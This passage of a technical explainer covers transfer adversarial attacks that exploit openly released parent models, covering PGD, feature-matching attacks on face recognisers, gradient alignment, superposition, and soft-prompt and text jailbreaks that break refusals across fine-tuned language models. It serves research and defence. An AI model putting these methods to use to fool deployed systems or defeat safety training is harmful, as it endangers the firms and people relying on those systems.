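# Transfer attacks through a shared parent model: how building on open base models exposes deployments, and what reduces it

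## Shared parents, surrogates and transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, an attacker uses a machine-learning model they control to find an input that makes it fail, then submits that input to a model they do not control. This matters to anyone who builds on an openly released model, because the release gives attackers a model closely related to the system they want to fool.

A firm that sells software for recognising employees' faces at an office door might build it on a public image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The firm downloads the encoder, adds a small classifier, trains the combined model on photographs of its client's staff and keeps it on its own servers. An outsider who has never used the product can download the same encoder.

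The public encoder is the *parent model*. The firm's product is a *child model*, meaning a model made from a parent's weights by fine-tuning, adding layers, merging or compression. If a second firm builds a passport reader on the same encoder, the two products are *sibling models*. The encoder may itself descend from an earlier release, and the chain of parents behind a model is its *lineage*. The *victim* is the deployed model that the outsider wants to fool, here the face recogniser. The *surrogate* is the model that the outsider holds and uses in its place, which could be the encoder itself or a child that the outsider fine-tuned from it. Either would be a *matched* surrogate because it shares the victim's parent. A surrogate from some other origin is *unmatched*. Other names that researchers use for these pairs include teacher and student, backbone and tuned model, and source and target.

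### How a child comes to share its parent's weights

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights. Developers of base models often choose a training task whose answers come from the data itself. For a language model, the task is to predict the next piece of text. For an image encoder, it may be restoring colour to a grey picture, reassembling a jigsaw of image patches or telling how far a photograph has been rotated. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) attacked public encoders trained on each of these three image tasks in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. Other encoders are trained on images that people labelled by hand. Training Google's InceptionV3 took two weeks on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images, according to Wang, Yao and colleagues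 (2018) in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. That is a small job by current standards, but it was already more than many small companies could manage.

The developer then publishes the weights as a file, with the code needed to run them. Anyone can now run the model privately, inspect its internal features and compute how each part of an input affects them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. One release can be the parent of many models. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3 language models underlie products for customer service, document processing and code generation. The firms that build such products fully control their own fine-tuning but not the pretraining, and they may not know what data went into it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that defenders are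 normally in this position.

A firm needs the least data and computation to make a child if it trains only the last layers. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the firm copies all but the last of the parent's N layers, adds a new final layer for its own categories, and freezes the weights of the first K layers. Only the new layer trains if K = N − 1, and some of the later copied layers also train if K is smaller. Starting from VGG-Face, a public network trained on 2.6 million face images, the researchers built a recogniser for 65 other people from ten pictures of each and reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture starting from random weights did little better than guessing.

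The firm can also let every weight change (K = 0). This needs more data and suits a task that differs a lot from the parent's. The child still starts from the parent's weights, and how far it moves from them depends on the data and the length of training.

Low-rank adapters, which are common with large models, lie somewhere between these. The firm keeps the parent's weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the child computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The firm can apply such corrections to every layer.

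Developers usually train a language model further, first on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning) and then on human judgements of which of several answers is better, often by reinforcement learning. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its refusals of harmful requests, comes from this preference training. It can happen before or after the model's public release. The parents that Tan and colleagues study had already received this training, so the downstream firms in their setting inherit the refusals too.

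### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes hardly visible to a person could alter an image classifier's answer. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the figures barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified.

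An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack has to produce the answer that the attacker chose. For example, if a system recognises employees at an office door, an untargeted attack might stop it from recognising an employee, while a targeted one could let a stranger in under a particular employee's name. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) counts an attack as a failure if it changes the prediction to any label other than the attacker's target.

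The *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the attacker allows. In most image studies it limits each pixel separately. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8, also written 8/255, lets each value move by up to eight steps in either direction. Wang and colleagues instead limited a score of structural distortion, arguing that it matches what people notice better than a sum of pixel differences does. A success rate means little without its budget, since a larger ε makes any attack easier.

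The standard way to find an adversarial example within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark. It repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input after t steps, starting from the original image or a random point close to it, $y$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ is the weights of the model the attacker is working on. The loss $L$ rises as the model's output moves away from $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased. PGD uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss rises, and leaves the weights fixed. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so every pixel with a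 nonzero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) gives ε divided by the number of steps as the usual choice of $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of inputs within ε of the original, and the projection $\Pi_S$ moves any pixel that has overshot back to the nearest permitted value.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is still unproven, but it explains why so many tests in this field use PGD.

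The formula uses $\theta$, which the firm keeps secret. The outsider can substitute the parent's weights, but the parent has no output for "employee 14", so there is no suitable label loss to raise. A *feature-level attack* avoids this problem by distorting the model's internal features instead of targeting its final output. Arakelyan and colleagues do this by replacing $L$ with one minus the cosine similarity between the features of the altered image and those of the clean one. The attack then requires no labels and no knowledge of the firm's task. It does require the random start, because this distance is at its minimum at the clean image, where the gradient is zero.

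Text requires a different search because a language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed by a small amount. An attacker has to choose among whole tokens, and gradients can at most help to pick which substitutions to try. The budget becomes the number of tokens changed or added, and a human reader can usually see the change. The aim also tends to differ, since most work on chatbots concerns *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that draw out content the model's safety training should lead it to refuse.

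### What the attacker knows about the victim

Researchers classify attacks by the access they assume. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, weights and gradients. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker can only send queries and observe outputs, and in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) they know neither the network's design nor its training data. *Grey-box* covers partial knowledge, such as the identity of the parent or the method of fine-tuning. In the *no-box* setting, the attacker has no access to the model and gets no feedback from it. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) gives the attacker only a small number of examples from the victim's problem domain. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) uses the term more broadly, for an attacker who cannot query the victim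 but knows what class of models it belongs to and can train a representative of that class.

The outsider in the opening case knows all of the parent's weights and none of the weights that the firm trained. This is a grey-box attack if classified by the attacker's knowledge, but often a no-box attack if classified by contact with the victim, because the outsider can do all the preparatory work without querying it. Papers handle this ambiguity differently, so the same threat has several names. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026), which studies models that decode brain signals recorded at the scalp, describes a public encoder and a private downstream model.

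| Study | What the attacker holds | Contact with the victim during preparation | Name for the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Parent's weights, and which layers the child froze | Very few queries, or none | White-box teacher, black-box student |
| Arakelyan and colleagues | Parent's weights, in some tests also details of the fine-tuning | None | Grey-box |
| Tan and colleagues | Parent's weights, and the fact that the victim descends from it | None | No-box, with white-box access to the source |
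| Cong and colleagues | Parent's weights, and a small labelled data set for the same task | None | Zero-query transfer |

Black-box attacks on image classifiers can need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries for each adversarial example, a range Arakelyan and colleagues cite, and a provider can limit or monitor traffic on that scale. In a transfer attack, the attacker does the trial and error on their own machine, so the provider has no attack traffic to limit or log until the finished input arrives. However, all four studies assume that the attacker has the right parent, and an attacker who guesses wrong is working with an unmatched surrogate.

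The *attack success rate* is the share of attack inputs that fool the model the attacker used to develop them, and the *transfer success rate* is the share that fool the victim. If an outsider alters 1,000 photographs, and 950 fool the surrogate while 400 fool the face recogniser, the first rate is 95% and the second is 40%. Some studies, however, count a transfer only when the input fools both models. It is fairly easy to judge whether an input fooled the model when the output is an image label, but for jailbreaks someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Tan and colleagues use another language model to decide, so its errors affect the measured rate.

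A transfer rate is also an average over many inputs. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will transfer to an unseen model. A 40% transfer rate may discourage an attacker who has only one attempt, while 5% could be enough for one who can freely submit thousands of images.

### From independent models to public parents

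Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial examples", also found that such examples transfer between models. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second, and built adversarial examples for each. The smallest changes that fooled the first network produced an error rate of 26.2% on the other network trained on the same half, but only 5.9% on the network trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same strength produced between 2.2% and 2.6%. When the researchers enlarged the adversarial changes by about 40 to 60%, from a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size stayed below 3%. The direction of the changes therefore transferred even to the network with different training data, but the changes had to be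 somewhat larger to cause many errors there.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used transferability as a method of attack. They compared neural networks with logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, again on handwritten digits. Between neural networks trained on separate subsets of the data, at least 49% of adversarial examples transferred. Across different techniques, the rates varied widely. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for a logistic regression model, and a decision tree 87.42%, while the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%, depending on which model the examples came from. The attacks were allowed to make large changes. In the neural-network comparison, each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about nine times the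 8/255 that is now a common setting, so these figures do not carry over to subtler attacks. They then trained a simple surrogate on the answers to 800 queries and used it to make inputs for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of them.

None of these surrogates shared weights with its victim, and transfer between unrelated models is still substantial. Awad and colleagues attacked conventionally trained image classifiers using smaller surrogates trained the same way. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a stronger method than PGD, they reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 32.88% on average. Transfer attacks therefore do not require a shared parent, and the added exposure from building on a public model is how much better an attack works when the surrogate shares that parent than when it does not.

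Early attackers had to build their own surrogate by collecting data or querying the victim. Public parent models removed most of that work. Wang and colleagues attacked child models through their parent in 2018. Rezaei and Liu's *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) eliminated the need for sample images from the victim's categories, and *Headless Horseman* (2020) did not need the victim's classification layer or labels. The same approach has since been used against language models and, by Cong and colleagues, against brain-signal decoders.

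Transfer attacks differ from both hidden backdoors and theft of the victim's weights. In a hidden backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the parent before anyone builds on it. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, the attacker publishes a doctored encoder as a harmless one. A transfer attack works against a parent that its developer released in good faith. The attacker only wants the victim's model to give the wrong answer, not to copy it. *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (2022) also separates these aims, listing weight theft under model extraction and apart from misclassification.

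## Why an attack on the parent carries over to its descendants

### Frozen encoders

Suppose the firm in the office-door example leaves the public encoder exactly as it downloaded it and trains only a classifier, or *head*, on top. Write h for the encoder and g for the head, so that the product computes g(h(x)) for a photograph x. An outsider has a photograph x of themselves and a photograph t of an employee. On their own copy of h, they look for an altered version x′ of their photograph with the same features as the employee's. If they find one, so that h(x′) = h(t), then

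$$g(h(x')) = g(h(t)) \quad \text{for every head } g.$$

The head receives only the features, so it must give both pictures the same label, regardless of how long the firm trained it or what weights it has. Any other product built on the same frozen encoder will also give x′ the same label it gives t.

Wang and colleagues built their attack on this argument, which they stated for any number K of frozen layers. If two pictures have the same features at layer K, they get the same output whatever the later layers do. In networks with shortcut connections that skip layers, the argument applies to whole blocks of layers. An exact match is rarely possible within a perturbation budget, so they minimised the Euclidean distance between the two sets of features. For untargeted attacks, they ran the search towards several target pictures and kept the closest match, and five targets were enough for a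 high success rate.

The head determines how close the match has to be. Suppose the head is linear, with a weight vector $w_c$ for each employee c, and gives t the label a. If the altered photograph's features are a distance r from h(t), the difference between the scores for a and another label b changes by at most $r\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert$. The altered photograph therefore gets label a whenever r is smaller than the distance from h(t) to the nearest boundary between a and another label. An employee whose features lie far from everyone else's is easier to impersonate than one who resembles a colleague.

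An attacker without a target pushes the features away from their starting point. This isn't guaranteed to change the descendant's output, because features can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary. It still works fairly well in practice. For example, a label-blind attack in *Headless Horseman* lowered a small image classifier's accuracy by more than 40%.

### Fine-tuned encoders

If the firm also trains the encoder, h becomes a different function h′, and a match under h need not be a match under h′. The triangle inequality limits how far apart the two pictures can end up:

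$$\lVert h'(x') - h'(t)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x') - h(t)\rVert + \lVert h'(x') - h(x')\rVert + \lVert h'(t) - h(t)\rVert$$

The new gap is at most the old gap plus the distances that fine-tuning moved the two pictures' features. If the old gap is 1 and fine-tuning moved each picture's features by 2, the new gap is at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A head that gives the employee's label to everything within 6 of h′(t) will therefore still accept the outsider.

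The bound often underestimates how well an attack transfers. If fine-tuning shifts the features of both pictures by the same vector, the gap between them doesn't change, however large the shift. A large movement therefore removes the guarantee that the attack survives, but it doesn't mean the attack fails. The same inequality, rearranged, also covers attacks that push features away from their starting point. For these attacks, the distortion in the child is at least the distortion in the parent minus the two movements.

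A firm can easily measure how much fine-tuning changed the features its model computes from ordinary photographs, but it is less likely to know how much the features changed for images altered by an attacker. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compares the two cases for vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The parent and its fine-tuned child had more similar features on adversarial images than on clean ones, so a check on clean images would have overstated how much the two models differed under attack. Children made by parameter-efficient methods, such as low-rank adapters, stayed closer to the parent, and the paper concludes that they are more susceptible.

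Distance from the parent also matters when every weight can change. *Renofeation* (2020) tested five ways of adapting a parent on five data sets and found that attacks succeeded less often the further the adapted model was from the parent. Fully fine-tuned models remained easy to fool, while models trained from fresh weights were robust to the same attack. This is a correlation across training methods that also differ in other ways, but it is what we would expect from the inequality. For language models, Tan and colleagues found that a linear readout of the parent's internal features predicts which attacks will survive fine-tuning.

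A child does not necessarily inherit its parent's general level of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares how vulnerable a range of encoders were on their original task and after adaptation. With full fine-tuning, vulnerability before and after adaptation was barely related for attacks tailored to individual images (a rank correlation of 0.12). The relation was stronger for universal perturbations, where one fixed pattern has to work on many images. A firm that picks a robust parent can't assume that full fine-tuning will preserve the robustness, even though particular attacks on that parent may still carry over.

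### Gradient alignment

Many attacks raise a loss instead of matching features, and for these the useful comparison is between the gradients of the surrogate and the victim. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give the general analysis. Let s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and v the gradient of the victim's loss L at the same input. For a small perturbation δ,

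$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot v.$$

An attacker who may make a change of total length ε, and who sees only the surrogate, does best to go straight along s, so δ = εs/‖s‖. Substituting this gives the rise in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{s\cdot v}{\lVert s\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access the attacker would use v itself, the cosine would be 1 and the rise would be ε‖v‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that the attacker keeps.

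A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is as likely to be negative as positive. A cosine of 0.3 between two gradients is more than a hundred times larger, although the gradients are still about 73 degrees apart. At that cosine, the attack keeps 30% of the white-box effect, and the attacker can make up the rest with a budget 3.3 times as large, as long as the approximation holds.

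When the budget limits each colour value separately, the formula changes slightly because the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of the sign of s. The share kept is then the fraction of the victim's total gradient magnitude on which the two signs agree, minus the fraction on which they disagree. A share of 30% means the signs agree on 65% of the magnitude. At that share, if a white-box attack needed a budget of 2/255, the transfer attack would need about 6.7/255, still below the common setting of 8/255.

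A shared encoder raises the cosine even when the heads are unrelated. By the chain rule, the victim's gradient is $J^{\top}p$, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's features with respect to the input and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. A surrogate on the same frozen encoder has gradient $J^{\top}q$, where q is the gradient of its own loss with respect to the features. If the encoder has 768 features, both gradients lie in a space of at most 768 dimensions instead of 150,528. Even if p and q point in random directions, the typical cosine is at least about 0.036, 14 times the earlier figure. It is higher if the encoder responds strongly to only a few directions, or if the two tasks are alike. Fine-tuning weakens this link because it changes J, and *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) has a theorem on the resulting mismatch for video models.

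The other factor in the formula, ‖v‖, depends only on the victim. A victim whose loss changes steeply with its input is more exposed to every surrogate. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), fine-tuned models tended to have smaller gradients than models trained from scratch and resisted a one-step white-box attack better, yet examples made on the source model fooled them more often. A smaller ‖v‖ and a larger cosine would produce both results.

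Demontis and colleagues tested the analysis on classifiers that separate handwritten eights from nines. They trained victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, using support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers and small neural networks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Pairs with a higher cosine had more similar perturbations, and the surrogate's attack caused closer to as many errors as the white-box attack. Tests on Android malware, in which the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app, showed the same pattern. None of the surrogates shared weights with a victim, and the largest neural network had two hidden layers of 200 units. The experiments support the link between alignment and transfer, but they did not measure the cosine between a modern encoder and its child.

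A firm can measure that itself without running an attack, because it holds both sets of weights. It can use the result to rank surrogates against one victim, but to rank two victims by exposure, it also needs to compare the size of their gradients.

### Where the linear estimate breaks down

The derivation assumes that the loss changes linearly around the input, which generally holds only for small perturbations. Demontis and colleagues note that it may also hold for larger ones if the classifier has little curvature, for example because of strong regularisation (a training penalty that keeps the model simple). A change that people hardly notice may still be too large for this assumption. For example, if input values run from 0 to 1, moving each of 150,528 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of total length 12.2.

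An attack can also raise the victim's loss without changing its answer. If the answer changes only after the loss has risen by a certain amount, an attack that keeps 30% of the white-box effect on loss may succeed every time or never, depending on how much its budget exceeds what a white-box attack would need.

Because PGD takes many steps, it can climb to a peak in the surrogate's loss that the victim's loss doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a surrogate's loss varied when they retrained it on fresh samples of the same data, and found that less complex surrogates varied less and transferred better. This held even when the surrogates had only 20% of the training data. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), training a surrogate to agree more closely with another model made its attacks transfer better, and the loss surface around those attacks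 was flatter. Transfer therefore depends on how smooth the surrogate's loss is as well as on whether it shares the victim's parent.

Transfer attacks sometimes do better than white-box ones, although the linear estimate implies they never can. In experiments where the attacker altered the training data instead of the input, Demontis and colleagues sometimes did more damage through a surrogate than by attacking the victim directly, and they note that others had seen the same with altered inputs. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, which can lead the search past poor local peaks in the victim's own loss. A firm that attacks its own model with PGD and finds it robust has therefore not established an upper limit on what transfer attacks can do.

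The results hardest to fit into a simple account come from attacks on real computer-vision services. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that pretrained surrogates were better for targeted attacks but not for untargeted ones. If pretraining had simply made the surrogate more similar to the victim, both should have improved. The result is consistent with the formula, because the cosine depends on the loss and the input, and an attacker uses different losses for the two aims. But it counts against summarising the relation between two models with a single similarity score. Two of the strongest white-box methods also transferred worse than most of the others. The paper suggests that attacks transfer poorly when they exploit too much detail of the surrogate, and that the gradient at the original image probably transfers best.

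### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

Altered images transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models. But in 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues, and separately Rando and colleagues, found that image jailbreaks hardly transferred between vision-language models (language models that also accept images). *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change, which can be in the input (a *data-space* attack) or directly in the values the network computes internally (a *representation-space* attack).

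They prove the difference for a pair of models that compute the same function. The first has features φ(x) and output w · φ(x). The second has features $Q^{-1}\varphi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$, where Q is an invertible matrix that cancels in the output. Any altered input therefore has the same effect on both. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the features, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation (or reflection) in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first model, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H. For H = 4,096, a common width for language models, that is about 0.016, and the chance that the attack does even a tenth as much harm to the second model is below three in a billion.

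The feature-level attacks discussed earlier count as data-space attacks here because the attacker changes only pixels, even though the objective is defined on internal features. Rotation preserves distances, so if x′ and t have nearly the same features in one model, they also do in a rotated copy of it. Rotation is an obstacle only to an attacker who changes the internal features directly.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on real models, starting with ten image classifiers that they trained to differ only in their random seed. Input perturbations worked about as well, or slightly worse, on classifiers that the attack had not used. Perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though they occasionally succeeded at the first layer. For language models, they used *soft prompts*, which are sequences of freely adjustable vectors that are placed before the text and needn't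 correspond to any words. Across eight independently developed models, sorted into three groups by width, soft prompts that broke one model's refusals rarely affected another's.

Gupta and colleagues got a different result for models with a common parent. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three data sets for up to 800 steps and saved a copy every 200 steps, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently, both between stages of one training run and between runs on different data, and many worked as well on the second model as on the one they were made for.

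The researchers compared the models' features on 100 text samples. The average cosine similarity between matching feature vectors was above 0.9 for every related pair and below 0.05 for every independent pair. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models agree on which samples are near each other and which are far apart. CKA was above 0.99 for related pairs, but it ranged from around 0.4 to as high as 0.99 for independent pairs. Rotating all of a model's features leaves the relations between samples unchanged, so CKA can't detect the misalignment that defeats a representation-space attack. Cosine similarity is therefore the better measure for a firm checking whether its child model still uses the parent's internal coordinates.

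The experiment can't show how transfer declines between high and low cosine similarity, because the related models all scored high on both measures and the independent models scored low on both. The fine-tuning was also fairly light, at 800 steps, and Gupta and colleagues report that their soft-prompt attacks were unstable from run to run. Most deployed chatbots accept text, not raw vectors, so an outsider could not submit a soft prompt to them. The finding matters mainly because it shows how little this fine-tuning changed the geometry that the children inherited.

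The vision-language tests show that shared lineage has to be judged separately for each component. Text attacks developed on two such models transferred to 14 others with success rates from 0 to 100%, with some sign of stronger transfer to models with the same underlying language model. Sharing an image encoder made little difference. A *projector*, a small trained network between the image encoder and the language model, converts image features into a form the language model can use, and the projectors' outputs differed widely between models. When Gupta and colleagues optimised an attack on the projector's output, against the language model alone, it did transfer. A common parent may therefore help an attacker little if the attack first has to pass through a part that each firm trained separately.

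### Feature geometry and superposition

Inheritance explains why a child's features resemble its parent's, but attacks also transfer between models that never shared weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Here a *feature* is a concept that the network represents as a direction in its internal space. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one concept partly activates others. An attacker can exploit this overlap by changing many apparently irrelevant parts of an input, each of which pushes the network slightly towards the wrong answer.

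Their toy model is a linear network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer. An encoder matrix W maps the input to this layer, and each class c has a readout vector $w_c$. The best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to $W^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$. Now take a second model whose encoder and readout vectors are the first model's multiplied by the same orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects them without changing lengths or angles. Its best perturbation is

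$$(QW)^{\top}(Qw_k - Qw_j) = W^{\top}Q^{\top}Q(w_k - w_j) = W^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

the same as before, because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. This is the paper's proposition on transfer, and it agrees with the argument of Gupta and colleagues: rotating the internal space ruins an attack on the internal numbers and leaves an attack on the input intact. What the two models need to share is the set of angles between their features.

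Stevinson and colleagues varied those angles by changing the training data. When neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle tended to appear together, separately trained models learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. When classes were linked only in pairs, the arrangements partly matched and transfer fell to 33%. When classes were unrelated, each model learned its own arrangement and transfer was 5%. These figures are averages over pairs of models, and the 33% result varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

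A toy model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, because the researchers control everything else. Here, they calculated the ideal attack and confirmed that PGD found nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When they removed the crowding by making the layer as wide as the number of classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The model can't show that the same mechanism dominates in a large network, and the 98%, 33% and 5% figures are not estimates for any deployed system. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

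Their tests on vision transformers support that caution. They inserted a narrow layer before the head and measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. For a ten-class task, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of width 2 and only 0.16 with width 10. Widening the layer did not make the models appreciably safer. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Something other than overlap in the final layer must account for most of the vulnerability in the models with wide layers, possibly overlap in earlier layers, which these tests did not measure. The researchers conjecture that superposition persists in much larger models, which have more dimensions but also represent more concepts, and they leave testing this to future work.

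In a side experiment, they took a vision transformer that others had pretrained on millions of images, fine-tuned it on the ten-class task and trained the narrow layer several times. Models trained from scratch on this task had arranged the classes similarly from run to run. The fine-tuned models reached nearly perfect accuracy and spaced the classes about evenly, but in a different order each time. Two firms that start from the same parent may therefore get heads whose class directions have little in common. An attack that exploits one model's class boundaries could then fail on its sibling, while an attack that matches features in their shared encoder would not depend on those boundaries in the same way.

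## How the way a base model is used sets the exposure

A firm that builds on a public model can start judging its exposure by asking how much of its product's computation an outsider could reproduce on their own hardware. The table lists eight common uses of a base model, ordered roughly from most to least computation shared with the parent.

| Use of the parent | What the attacker holds | What the attacker lacks |
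|---|---|---|
| Served unchanged, through an API or in-house | The victim's own weights | The wrapper around the model |
| Quantised, or given only a system prompt | The weights before rounding, or the model without its prompt | The rounding method, or the text of the prompt |
| Frozen encoder with a new head | The whole encoder | The head, and often its list of labels |
| Low-rank adapters | The fixed weight matrices | The corrections that the firm trained |
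| Full fine-tuning | The starting value of every weight | The final values |
| Long further training | A more distant starting point | The final values and usually the data |
| Merging several children | The common parent, and any component that its maker published | The merging method and the unpublished components |
| Distillation into a new model | The model whose outputs trained the victim | All of the victim's weights |

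### Unchanged, prompted and quantised models

An attack on an unchanged base model is hardly a transfer attack, because the attacker's copy has the same weights as the deployed one. The attacker lacks only the details of the wrapper, which is the processing around the model. For an image classifier, the wrapper is the cropping, resizing and compression applied before the image reaches the model. For a chatbot, it is the system prompt (standing instructions that the firm places before every conversation), any documents the product retrieves, and the filters that check requests and answers. An input that works on the bare model may fail against the wrapper, but the attacker can build a similar one and test inputs against it.

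Running the model in-house doesn't hide its weights either. It does limit who can submit inputs, though often less than the firm expects. For example, a private assistant that summarises incoming email still processes text written by strangers.

A system prompt changes the context in which the model reads an input, so a copy without that prompt gives slightly different outputs. The attacker can allow for this by testing an input under several plausible prompts. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Rounding moves a weight by at most 0.2% of the range the levels cover if there are 256 equally spaced levels (8 bits), and by at most 3.3% if there are 16 (4 bits). If the firm used a standard tool with its default settings, the attacker can run the same tool and get the same model, or nearly the same.

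### Frozen encoders

Wang and colleagues describe their 2018 work as the first extensive study of vulnerabilities that pass from a public model to its child models. They tested the feature-matching attack described earlier on four child models, using 1,000 random pairs of source and target images for each.

| Child model | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
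| Iris recognition | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attacker did best by matching features at the last frozen layer. Against the face recogniser, targeted attacks succeeded at least 88.4% of the time when they matched layer 13 or later, but only 1.2% of the time at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers respond to lines and edges, which are hard to imitate when the perturbation must stay small. Against the traffic-sign model, success peaked at layer 10 and fell at deeper layers, which fine-tuning had changed in the child model.

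The children in the four rows also differ in task and perturbation budget, and in some cases in parent, so the rows are not a controlled test of freezing. The iris model was so sensitive to noise that untargeted attacks worked at almost any layer. A further test does support the idea that the parent's features matter more than its labels. When the researchers used a strong conventional attack on the labels instead of the features, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled any of the four children.

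The study also shows why firms freeze so many layers. When Wang and colleagues cut the face recogniser's training set from 90 pictures per person to 50, a child model with only its head trained still reached 97.69% accuracy. Freezing two fewer layers reduced accuracy to 19.1%. A firm with little data may therefore have no practical alternative to training only the head, which is the most exposed design.

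The researchers then followed the public tutorials of three machine-learning platforms. Targeted attacks succeeded 96.5%, 99.4% and 88.0% of the time against head-only children built on Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit and PyTorch, respectively. They succeeded 87.4% of the time against a PyTorch child whose weights could all change, compared with 1.1% for the flower task. The PyTorch child had trained for only 25 passes over the data at a low learning rate, so its weights had probably changed little. The PyTorch task was also easier to attack because it had only two classes (ants and bees), so any wrong answer was the one the attacker intended. Still, a firm can't assume a model is safe just because it was fully fine-tuned.

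Later work made attacks on encoders easier to reuse. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an attacker who uses a public encoder to make a single pattern or patch, then applies it to many images to try to mislead every classifier built on that encoder, without knowing the downstream tasks. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* aims to make those classifiers output a chosen label, and requires the attack to still work after fine-tuning.

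### Adapters and fine-tuning

When a firm fine-tunes with low-rank adapters, the attacker lacks the correction BA but has the much larger matrix W. *Downstream Transfer Attack* found models adapted this way more exposed than fully fine-tuned ones. If the firm also publishes the adapter, the attacker has the whole model.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the other early study, published in 2020, compared children with models that had no shared parent. It tested a single-gradient-step attack on image classifiers trained in three ways. The surrogate and victim either started from separate random weights, were siblings, or were parent and child, with the victim fine-tuned from the surrogate.

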